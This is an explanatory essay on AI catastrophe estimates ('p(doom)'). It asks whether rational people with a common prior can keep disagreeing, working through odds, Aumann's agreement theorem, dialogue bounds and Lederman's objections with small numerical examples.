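# Can rational people share a prior and still disagree about the chance of AI catastrophe?

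## The question and the size of the disagreement

For some years, researchers, company heads and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This probability is nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Many of the people estimating it have read the same arguments, yet their estimates range from about zero to about one. Philosophers and economists have long been interested in such disagreements because the standard theory of rational belief seems to allow few of them. The question is whether people who disagree this much about AI can all be rational, and in particular whether they could have started with the same initial beliefs.

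Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance at 99.99%, near the top of the range, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, September 2026). The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against such numbers, opens with a list that puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at 95 to 100% and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who now runs AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in Scribner, 2026).

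Several of the best-known estimates fall in between. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he was echoing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned with a warning of his own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that his figure was 10 to 20%, and added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

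These people were answering different questions on different occasions, so their numbers are hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers a cleaner comparison. In 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks debating the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, using a single definition. It covered extinction and also "unrecoverable collapse", which meant a world population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. At the end, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the skeptical group. The institute picked the two groups because they disagreed, so we can't infer from this gap how far apart two informed people usually are, but a very wide gap can persist after long and careful discussion.

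### Measuring the gap

Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe is stating a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The 20% is not a frequency, because nobody can repeat this century and count how often catastrophe occurs. A person's *prior* is the set of credences they hold before taking a given body of evidence into account. The standard rule for revising these credences is to *conditionalize*, which means that after learning the evidence, a person's new credence in a claim equals their earlier credence in that claim given the evidence.

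The rule is easiest to apply to *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

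Suppose a box holds five coins, one of which has heads on both sides. Anna draws a coin without looking. Her prior that it is the two-headed coin is 20%, or odds of 0.25. She then tosses it. Each head is twice as likely with the two-headed coin as with an ordinary one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles her odds. After three heads in a row, her odds are 2 and her credence is two thirds. Evidence that doubles or halves the odds is one *bit* of evidence, so Anna has received three bits.

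The concerned group's median of 20% is odds of 0.25, and the skeptical group's median of 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. The ratio between them is about 208, or 7.7 bits. The median skeptic is like someone who drew a coin from a box of 833, where one coin is two-headed and the rest are fair. That person would need to see eight heads in a row to reach at least a 20% chance that the coin is two-headed.

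Those eight heads wouldn't bring the two people into agreement, though. Anna, with her box of five, would be above 98% after seeing the same tosses. As long as the two agree on the likelihood ratio, the evidence multiplies both their odds by the same number, so their odds still differ by a factor of 208. Their percentages will eventually converge (after twenty heads both are above 99.9%), but only because neither can go above 100%.

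Measuring disagreements in odds also changes which ones look large. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that the two groups' estimates differed 250-fold, which is the ratio of their starting probabilities, 25% and 0.1%. Their starting odds differed by a factor of 333, or 8.4 bits, and that gap narrowed by about 0.7 bits over eight weeks of debate. Ratios of probabilities work well enough near zero but mislead near one. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is only five times the concerned group's 20%, but the odds differ by a factor of about 40,000, or 15.3 bits, which puts him about twice as far from the concerned group as the skeptics are. Andreessen's 0% can't be placed on this scale. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who literally meant it. Most people who say "zero" presumably mean something too small to bother with.

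### Different questions under one name

Some of the spread in estimates is only a difference in what people mean by "doom." Scribner points out that some use it for literal extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

The definition of catastrophe can greatly change a person's estimate of its chance. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents separate guesses for separate outcomes by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years. The odds of the second outcome are 3.4 times those of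 the first, a difference of 1.8 bits that comes from the change in definition and not from new information about AI.

Two people who both answer "about 20%" could also be worried about largely different futures. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die at 20%, but the chance of both at only 11%. In the other half of his takeover cases, most people survive. The remaining 9 percentage points of mass death involve no takeover and come from such things as more destructive wars.

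Estimates also depend on the deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Speakers and reporters often leave the deadline vague. The L.A. Times article gives Hubinger's window as "within the next decade" in its text and as "this decade" in the summary above it. The two deadlines are about six years apart, and people who expect very fast progress could place a good part of the risk in those years.

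Estimates also differ in what they assume. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes the probability of extinction this century from the probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Someone who thought such AI had an even chance of arriving by 2100, and a 20% chance of ending humanity if it did, would answer about 10% to the first question and 20% to the second. Estimates can also differ in what they assume people will do about the danger. Anyone who expects laws, pauses and better safety research to help should give a higher estimate when assuming that nobody intervenes. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay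 attention to AI risk, which would not have been a reason to change an estimate that assumed no intervention.

Lohn suspects a subtler confusion about what sort of quantity people are reporting. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might answer 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. Asked how strongly the evidence supports a star, you might answer 1/6, since you know of only one. Asked how far a star remains possible, you might answer 4/6, since only two sides are certainly blank. In odds, the lowest and highest of these answers differ tenfold. An expert who answers "20%" might be weighing the evidence for catastrophe against the evidence for safety, or might be reporting only how much positive evidence there is and leaving the rest as ignorance. Lohn proposes asking for probability,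 support and possibility separately, which seems sensible, though only the probability matters for comparing people by Bayes' rule.

How much of the gap between the two medians could confusions like these explain? Not much of it, I would have been tempted to guess before seeing the definitions, and

 the definitions bear the guess out. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute study worked with the same event and the same deadline. The arrival of the technology can't account for the gap either: the skeptics' median chance of powerful AI by 2100 (AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains) was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the estimates conditional on its arrival would be roughly 0.13% and 23%, as far apart as before.

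The size of a real disagreement still depends heavily on the question. The institute also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. The median answers were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, a gap of 0.6 bits. The two sides nearly agree that AI may well do terrible harm at some point, but they disagree about whether it will destroy humanity, or end civilization for good, within this century.

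### Where a lasting gap can come from

Suppose two people start with the same credences, called a *common prior*, and then learn exactly the same evidence E. If both conditionalize, they assign the same probability, P(H | E), to any claim H, so they can't rationally end up at 20% and 0.12%. If a gap lasts, they must differ in what they mean by the claim, in how they reason, in their priors or in their evidence.

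Differences of meaning account for part of the spread among public figures but for little of the gap between the two medians.

Reasoning is a more serious candidate. Conditionalizing is a standard for an ideal reasoner who never miscalculates and immediately sees everything that follows from the evidence. Nobody arrives at a p(doom) that way. Hinton calls such numbers gut feelings, and *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a critique reissued in 2026, stresses that they don't come from any validated model or method. That is a fair warning to a government that wants to base policy on them. It is still worth asking whether two gut feelings 7.7 bits apart could both be reasonable, because a gut feeling can be far too high or far too low for the evidence its owner has.

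AI catastrophe has no obvious class of past events on which to base a prior. One could count it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe befalling a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that each description suggests a different probability and that there is no principled way to choose among them. It also claims that credences of 95% and 50% can both be perfectly coherent and that no observation could settle which is right. If reason required only coherence, nearly any prior would do, and nearly everyone in the debate could be rational. Many philosophers think reason requires more. The claim about observations also looks too strong, since participants on both sides of the institute's study named events, due by 2030, that would change their estimates, though most of the changes would be modest.

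The remaining possible source of disagreement is evidence, and people do come to the question with different information. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Unfamiliarity may reduce concern, but people who think the danger is slight also have little reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain the two medians, because participants in the study that produced them could summarize the other side's arguments well and still disagreed.

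Even a difference in evidence may not justify a lasting disagreement. If a colleague with the same prior reports a credence far from yours, you can infer from her report that she has seen something you haven't, and you should take that into account. The mathematician Robert Aumann formalized this idea in his agreement theorem, which proves that under certain conditions two such people can't knowingly go on disagreeing.

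## What the agreement theorem proves

Suppose two people start from the same prior and then learn different things. Each now has a *posterior* for some claim, meaning their credence given what they have learned. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that these posteriors must be equal if they are common knowledge between the two people. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

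Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across Aumann's paper in the summer of 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result. Under Aumann's conditions, people can expect to agree without comparing their evidence. Neither person even needs to know what sort of evidence the other has, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement*.

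### States, partitions and common knowledge

The theorem relies on a simple model of knowledge. A *state* describes one way the world could be in every respect that matters to the question, including what each person knows. The simplest version has finitely many states, and the common prior gives each a positive probability. A claim is the set of states in which it is true.

Each person has an *information partition*, which divides the states into separate cells. She can tell which cell the true state is in, but she can't tell apart the states within a cell. Her posterior for a claim A is therefore the prior probability of A given her cell:

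P(A | cell) = P(A and cell) / P(cell)

Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and a claim that is true in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Ann knows that the state is 1 or 2. The claim is true in one of those two states, so her posterior for it is 1/2. Bob knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and the claim is true in one of those three, so his posterior is 1/3.

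Ann can also work out that Bob's posterior is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible, states 1 and 2. Bob can work out that Ann's is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 in any of the three states he considers possible. So two people with the same prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree.

They can do so because Bob's posterior isn't common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the state might be 3. If it were, Ann would think it might be 4, and in state 4 Bob would be certain of the claim. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior is 1/3, and common knowledge would require him to know this.

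We can find out what is common knowledge without checking every link in the chain. We start with the true state and add every state that Ann or Bob can't tell apart from it. Then we add every state that either of them can't tell apart from those, and repeat until there are none left to add. The resulting set, M, is the smallest event that is common knowledge, and a proposition is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* has a proof that this is equivalent to the endless definition. If we start from state 1, Ann's cell adds state 2, Bob's adds state 3, and Ann's other cell then adds state 4, so M contains all four states. Bob's posterior would not be 1/3 in state 4, so that posterior isn't common knowledge in state 1.

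### The proof

The first step of the proof is that M is made up of whole cells of Ann's partition and also of whole cells of Bob's. If M contained only part of one of Ann's cells, some state inside M would look the same to her as a state outside it, and the procedure above would have added the outside state. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for A is some number a. Then her posterior is a in every state in M, so for each of her cells C inside M,

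P(A and C) = a × P(C)

Add up these equations for all of her cells in M. The left sides add up to P(A and M) and the right sides to a × P(M), which gives

a = P(A and M) / P(M) = P(A | M)

If it is also common knowledge that Bob's posterior is b, the same steps applied to his cells give b = P(A | M). Because the two share a prior, P(A | M) is the same for both, so a = b.

Suppose an onlooker has the same prior as Ann and Bob but knows only what is common knowledge between them. If Ann would have ended up at 20% whatever she had learned, the onlooker should also be at 20%, because the average of many 20% estimates is 20%. If Bob would have ended up at 0.12% whatever he had learned, the onlooker should be at 0.12%. The theorem holds because the onlooker can't be at both.

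In the four-state example, the onlooker knows nothing and assigns a probability of 1/2. Ann's posterior is 1/2 in every state. Bob's is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, which also averages to 1/2. But because his posterior varies within M, it doesn't have to equal the average in any particular state.

### How announcements lead to agreement

Ann and Bob can get to common knowledge by talking, and they don't need to describe their evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied conversations in which two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current posteriors, and each conditionalizes on what the other has just announced. Here is what Ann and Bob would announce in each of the four states if Ann went first:

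| True state | Ann | Bob | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (claim true) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 (claim false) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 (claim false) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (claim true) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true state is 1, so the conversation follows the first row. Bob learns nothing when Ann says "1/2", because she would have said it in any state. Bob then says "1/3", which publicly rules out state 4. Ann and Bob both already knew that the state wasn't 4, but it wasn't common knowledge until now. If the state were 3, Ann would now know it and say "0". She says "1/2" again, so Bob can rule out state 3. That leaves him with states 1 and 2, so he says "1/2" too.

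Ann said the same number twice, but Bob learned something only from the second announcement, because what he can learn depends on what else she might have said at that point.

Such a conversation must end in agreement if there are finitely many states. Each announcement either shrinks the set of states not yet publicly ruled out or leaves it unchanged, and a finite set can shrink only so many times. Eventually Ann and Bob each make an announcement that rules out nothing. Each would then have announced the same posterior in every remaining state, so both posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

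Agreement may take many steps. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. In one example from their 2023 paper, the announcements run 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The first speaker says 3/4 every time, while the second says 1/4 twice and then switches to 3/4. With each repetition, the speakers rule out states in which one of them would have been certain.

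Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that almost any finite sequence of announcements could be the opening of a rational conversation between people with a common prior. The only exception is that if one speaker announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately, because a rational person who is certain must have something like a proof. If Marc Andreessen's 0% were literal and rational, everyone who shared his prior and trusted his reasoning would have to adopt it on hearing it. For less extreme numbers, we can't conclude from a transcript in which neither side changes their estimate that either side is irrational or that their priors differ.

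In the model, once Alice has told Bob her credence, she should expect his next credence to equal hers on average. Aaronson credits this result to the economist Robin Hanson. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of being built by 2050, and Alice tells him that she gives them 90%. She should then expect his new credence to average 90%, rather than 10 or 15%. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

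In the table, for example, when Bob says "1/3" in state 1, he thinks states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. Ann's next numbers in those states would be 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which average 1/3.

Real arguments about AI don't seem to go this way. Under the theorem's assumptions, a member of the concerned group who told a skeptic "20%" would have to expect a reply of 20% on average, with any chance of a lower number offset by some chance of a higher one. Most people who know the debate would expect a reply well below 20%, and they would have been right about the two groups' medians after eight weeks. If she also expects a lower number on average, she must think that she and the skeptic have different priors, or that one of them isn't reasoning or listening as the model requires.

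### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Two people can agree without having pooled what they know. This happens in the four-state example if Bob can instead tell {1, 3} from {2, 4}. The claim is still true in states 1 and 4, and Ann can still tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}. Each of these cells contains one state where the claim is true and one where it is false, so both posteriors are 1/2 in every state, and this is common knowledge from the start. Ann and Bob could tell each other "1/2" forever without learning anything.

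Yet their combined evidence settles whether the claim is true. If the true state is 1, Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, and Bob knows that it is 1 or 3. If they told each other their evidence and not just their credences, they would both know immediately that the state is 1 and be certain that the claim is true.

A forum post, *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives a more familiar case. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private, and the claim is that they rolled the same number. Whatever they roll, each has a credence of 1/6 in the claim. Once Alice tells Bob that she rolled a six, he knows whether the claim is true.

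In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1, one step of their process takes the two people to the posterior they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. The cases are rare because they depend on exact ties. If the probabilities of the four states shift slightly, to 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, Ann's posterior becomes about 51% when the state is 1 or 2, and about 49% when it is 3 or 4. When she says "51%", Bob can work out that the state is 1 or 2. If he already knows that it is 1 or 3, he concludes that it is 1 and replies "100%".

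This is less reassuring for people than for ideal reasoners. Bob has to know exactly what Ann would say in every possible situation, and she has to report her credence precisely enough for him to tell those situations apart. If she rounds both 51% and 49% to "about half", he can't. People usually estimate the chance of AI catastrophe in round numbers, and nobody can work backward from "20%" to the arguments and experiences behind it. Two people who both say "20%" may have different reasons, and either might change their estimate a lot on hearing the other's.

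The forum post also gives an example in which two people start out agreeing and both change their estimates after talking. A coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and it lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favors heads. When Abigail tells Benjamin her estimate, his rises to about 94%, because she may have seen the same flip, which would tell him nothing new, or the other flip, which would mean that both landed heads. If they told each other which flips they saw, they would end up at 90% if they had seen the same flip and about 99% if they had seen different ones.

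Benjamin treats Abigail's credence as evidence of what she has seen. The two are not splitting the difference, because their credences did not differ. People who simply move toward each other's numbers may also end up agreeing, but they are not treating those numbers as evidence.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson found that the length of the conversation needed to reach agreement doesn't explain why people go on disagreeing, at least for moderate probabilities. He had suspected that it might, since a finite conversation can still be impossibly long. He required only approximate agreement, meaning that the two credences are within some margin ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ under the shared prior. If two people take turns announcing their exact credences, they need at most 1/(δε²) announcements to reach it, however much each of them knows.

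The proof tracks the average square of the speaker's credence, taken over all the states. Let a be the credence that Ann has just announced and b Bob's credence after hearing it. Given a, the average of b is a, which is the fact about expectations that Alice had to respect in the quantum computing example. It follows that

average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)²

If a and b still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than δε². So every announcement that fails to produce approximate agreement raises the average square by more than δε². Credences never exceed 1, so the average square can't either, and approximate agreement must come within 1/(δε²) announcements. In the table of Ann and Bob's announcements, the average squares for the four columns are 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 3/8, and they stop rising once Ann and Bob agree.

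An exact credence could have infinitely many decimal places, so Aaronson also considered much shorter messages. In this version, an onlooker shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private evidence. In each message, Ann or Bob says only whether their own credence is well above the onlooker's, well below it, or neither. Each message takes two bits (binary digits), and the number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²). For any fixed chance of success, order 1/ε² bits of conversation are enough.

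This is encouraging for ordinary disagreements. Two people who announce their exact credences need at most 64 announcements to have at least a 75% chance of coming within 25 percentage points of each other. Aaronson remarks that the world would look very different if any two people could do this well on global warming after talking for an hour.

When probabilities are very small, two people can agree to within ε and still have very different odds, because ε measures the absolute difference between their credences. Someone at 0.12% and someone at 1% count as agreeing when ε = 0.01, though their odds differ by a factor of about 8.4, or three bits of evidence. Telling them apart requires a smaller margin, such as ε = 0.001. Then 1/ε² is a million, so the bound is of order a million bits, or half a million two-bit messages. Even that margin would count 0.12% and 0.03% as agreement, though the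 odds differ by a factor of four.

A million bits is an upper limit, and the conversation could be far shorter. Aaronson's best lower limit for all methods of communication grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, which is about ten for ε = 0.001. He also found cases in which announcing credences in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages while a better scheme takes two. So his result no longer guarantees quick agreement when probabilities are small, but it doesn't show that agreement is slow.

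The guarantee is also limited because its probability of success comes from the shared prior. With δ = 1%, the two people may still disagree in a set of states with a total prior probability of 1%. If both initially gave AI catastrophe a 0.5% chance, that set could include every state in which it happens.

Aaronson's result about the length of conversations also doesn't count the computation people must do. He designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners well enough that an observer couldn't tell the difference. The time it takes doesn't grow with the amount they know, but it is exponential in 1/ε⁶. With ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

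### Who is right, and people with different priors

Neither the theorem nor Aaronson's bound implies that people who agree are right. In state 2 of the first example, the claim is false, yet a rational conversation raises Bob's probability for it from 1/3 to 1/2. This is bad luck rather than a mistake, because he can't tell state 2 from state 1, where the same conversation moves him toward the truth.

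The shared prior could also be a bad one. Aaronson notes that the truth may lie in states that both people consider vanishingly unlikely, and that his results don't rule this out. Two people who ignored all their evidence and always answered "1/2" would agree from the start. If everyone in the AI debate settled on a 5% chance of catastrophe, their agreement alone wouldn't show that 5% was a good estimate.

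The theorem also doesn't apply to people with different priors. The proof shows that Ann and Bob each have a posterior equal to their own prior probability of the claim given M, and only the assumption of a common prior makes these the same number. Suppose that one person starts at 20%, another starts at 0.12%, and neither has any private evidence. They can make their credences common knowledge and still disagree while both follow Bayes' rule, because neither learns anything from the other's number.

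Harvey Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof of the agreement theorem relies on assumptions that his statement of it leaves out, such as that both people have common knowledge of which prior they share. If Lederman is right, two rational people who debated for eight weeks and remained at 20% and 0.12% could still have started from the same prior, even though the debate would seem to have made their credences about as close to common knowledge as people's credences ever get.

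## How people with the same prior can still disagree

### Evidence they haven't shared

The simplest way for two people with a common prior to reach very different credences is to learn different things and not share them. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a 1% credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, or odds of 1/99. Ann then gets private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises her odds to 20/99 and her credence to about 17%. Bob gets private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers his odds to 0.1/99 and his credence to about 0.1%. Neither has made a mistake, yet their odds now differ by a factor of 200, almost as much as the two medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

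If Ann and Bob pool their evidence and the two bodies of evidence are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 2. Both then have odds of 2/99, or a credence of about 2%, whereas averaging their credences would have given 8.5%. The evidence is independent if Ann's makes Bob's no more or less probable, both when we assume a catastrophe is coming and when we assume it isn't. If both had read the same worrying paper, with a likelihood ratio of 2, the rest of Ann's evidence would have a ratio of 10 and the rest of Bob's a ratio of 0.05. Counting the paper once, all their evidence together would have a ratio of 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, and both should go back to 1%.

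In the AI dispute, private evidence could be an unpublished test result or the experience of watching an unreleased model do something alarming. It could also be years of trying to make AI systems work in hospitals and seeing how often they fail. Some of this evidence is hard to put into words, such as an experienced engineer's sense of which faults are easy to fix.

Differences in evidence probably explain some of the spread among people who have never talked. They don't explain well why people still disagree after talking, because Ann doesn't need to see Bob's evidence to use it. If she knows that he started at 1% and now says 0.1%, she can divide his new odds by his old ones to get the likelihood ratio of his evidence. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) call a person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. That includes tacit knowledge, since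 an engineer who can't explain a hunch can still give a probability. But Ann can't tell from Bob's probability how much of his evidence overlaps with hers.

A common prior also limits how many people we should expect to have evidence as strong as Ann's. A rational person's credence after seeing evidence must equal, on average, her credence before. Someone who starts at 1% therefore has at most about a 6% chance of reaching 17% or higher. If everyone started at 1%, we should expect no more than about 6% of people to be that worried, though the share could be larger if many of them had seen the same evidence. Experience building AI doesn't seem to produce agreement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have both spent their careers on neural networks, and they disagree widely about the risk.

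### Estimates that are known but not commonly known

In the four-state example, Ann and Bob knew each other's credences and still disagreed, because at some level in the chain of "I know that you know", one of them didn't know. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) considered two people who have different priors but agree on which states are possible. He proved that, for any finite number of levels, there is a model in which they share a prior and each keeps the same beliefs, beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on up to that level. So two people could know each other's estimates through a thousand levels, remain at 20% and 0.12%, and still have a common prior.

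The agreement theorem can still be relevant to real people, even though nobody keeps track of more than a few levels, because reasonable confidence at every level matters more than certainty at a thousand levels. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with *p-belief*, which is belief to a degree of at least p. An event is *evident p-belief* if, whenever it occurs, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. Two people's credences are *common p-belief* if an evident p-belief event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, both people are at least p confident of what the two credences are.

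In the four-state example, where the true state is 1, Ann is certain that the state is 1 or 2 whenever it is. Bob thinks states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, so he gives this event a probability of 2/3. In states 1 and 2, Ann and Bob are each certain that her credence is 1/2 and his is 1/3. These credences are therefore common 2/3-belief.

Monderer and Samet proved that if two people's credences are common p-belief, they can't differ by more than 2(1 − p). *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman 1996) lowered the limit to 1 − p. With p = 2/3, Ann's and Bob's credences can differ by at most 1/3, and they differ by 1/6.

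Neeman's proof resembles Aumann's. He considers all the states in which Ann p-believes the evident event, and all those in which Bob does. Weighted by the prior, at least a fraction p of Ann's states are also Bob's, and vice versa. Ann's credence is an average over her states. If the claim has probability x within the overlap, her credence must therefore lie between px and px + (1 − p), whatever the claim's probability outside the overlap. The same is true of Bob's credence, so the two can differ by at most 1 − p.

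The medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by about 19.9 percentage points, so they could be common p-belief only if p were about 80% or less. People who have read each other's numbers in a newspaper may well have that much doubt about what the other person thinks, or about what the other thinks they think. That much doubt is less plausible among people who have spent weeks exchanging estimates of one carefully defined event.

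Knowing each other's estimates only vaguely doesn't leave people much more room to disagree either. Cowen and Hanson point out that two people with a common prior must agree even if all they commonly know is that one estimate is at least as high as the other. Both estimates have the same average over the states that are not publicly ruled out, so if one is never lower than the other, it can never be higher. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian proved in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) that if Ann and Bob share a prior, and it is common knowledge that her credence lies in one range and his in another, the ranges must overlap.

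Their theorem also covers near-common knowledge, with two margins of error. The margin δ measures how far an event falls short of being one that both people can recognize exactly, and ε is the chance that the ranges are wrong when the event occurs. Each person's range must then contain a credence that is within (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ) of one in the other's range. If both margins are 2%, that is about 6 percentage points. "Between 10 and 30%" and "below 1%" are more than 9 points apart, so they don't meet this condition. Aaronson found that two people who add random noise to their messages can still reach approximate agreement, in a number of messages of the same order as without the noise.

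Like Aaronson's margin ε, though, all these limits are in percentage points, so two small probabilities can satisfy them and still be very far apart in odds. Neeman's example of a gap that reaches the limit, with p = 0.99, has three states with probabilities 1/101, 99/101 and 1/101. Ann can tell only whether the state is 3, and Bob can tell only whether it is 1. If a claim is true only in state 3 and the true state is 2, Ann gives the claim 0 and Bob gives it 1%, and these credences are common 0.99-belief. A slight change to the example would put Ann at one in a million instead of zero. So two people with a common prior can have very nearly common knowledge that one is at 1% and the other at one in a million, although it would take more than 13 bits of evidence to move one to the other's position.

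### Lederman's hidden assumptions

Lederman objects that Aumann's proof needs four things to be common knowledge besides the two credences: which prior the two people share, that both conditionalize, that each knows what she knows, and that each updates only on truths. These assumptions go unstated because Aumann's model imposes the corresponding rules in every state, and whatever is true in every state is automatically common knowledge.

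Lederman builds cases in which each rule holds in the actual state but fails in some other state that the people can't publicly rule out. His first example has six states and two people, Evens and Odds, who consider the claim that the state's number is even. Evens's prior gives every state a probability of 1/6. Odds has the same prior in states 1, 2 and 3, but in states 4, 5 and 6 his prior gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five.

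| True state | Claim | Evens considers possible | Odds considers possible | Odds's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | same as Evens's |
| 2 | true | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | same as Evens's |
| 3 | false | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | same as Evens's |
| 4 | true | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | favors state 5 |
| 5 | false | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | favors state 5 |
| 6 | true | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | favors state 5 |

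Suppose the true state is 1. Evens always considers one even and one odd state possible and thinks them equally likely, so her credence that the state is even is 1/2 in every state. Odds's credence is 1/3 in states 1 to 3, where one of his three equally likely states is even. In states 4 to 6, the two even states have a combined prior probability of 2/9 and all three states have 6/9, so his credence is again 1/3. Neither person's credence varies from state to state, so both credences are common knowledge. Evens and Odds share a prior and, in state 1, both conditionalize on it correctly, but they still disagree.

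With Evens's prior, Odds would have given the claim 2/3 in states 4 to 6. His credence would then have varied from state to state, and Evens would have learned something on hearing "1/3". With his different prior, Odds's credence doesn't vary, so Evens learns nothing from hearing it. In state 1, both of them know that they share a prior. But Odds thinks the state may be 3, and in state 3 Evens would think it might be 4, where their priors differ.

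In another of Lederman's examples, two people have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and they end up with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. It is easy to imagine two AI researchers with the same training who start from the same prior but can't say what it was, since nobody can write down a full prior over futures with advanced AI. Lederman adds that even a perfectly rational person may be unsure what the correct prior is. He isn't certain whether the correct prior would make a disputed theory about spacetime more or less likely than not, and he thinks anyone who is certain is overconfident.

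The other three assumptions can fail in the same way. One person may conditionalize correctly while another can't rule out that she doesn't. In Lederman's example, Diotima reasons correctly in the actual state, but Arnheim can't exclude a state in which she would have misjudged the evidence. It is common knowledge between them that he gives a claim a probability of 1/3 and she gives it 1/2. Lederman concedes that this couldn't happen if their rationality were also common knowledge. But many people on each side of the AI dispute suspect the other side of reasoning badly.

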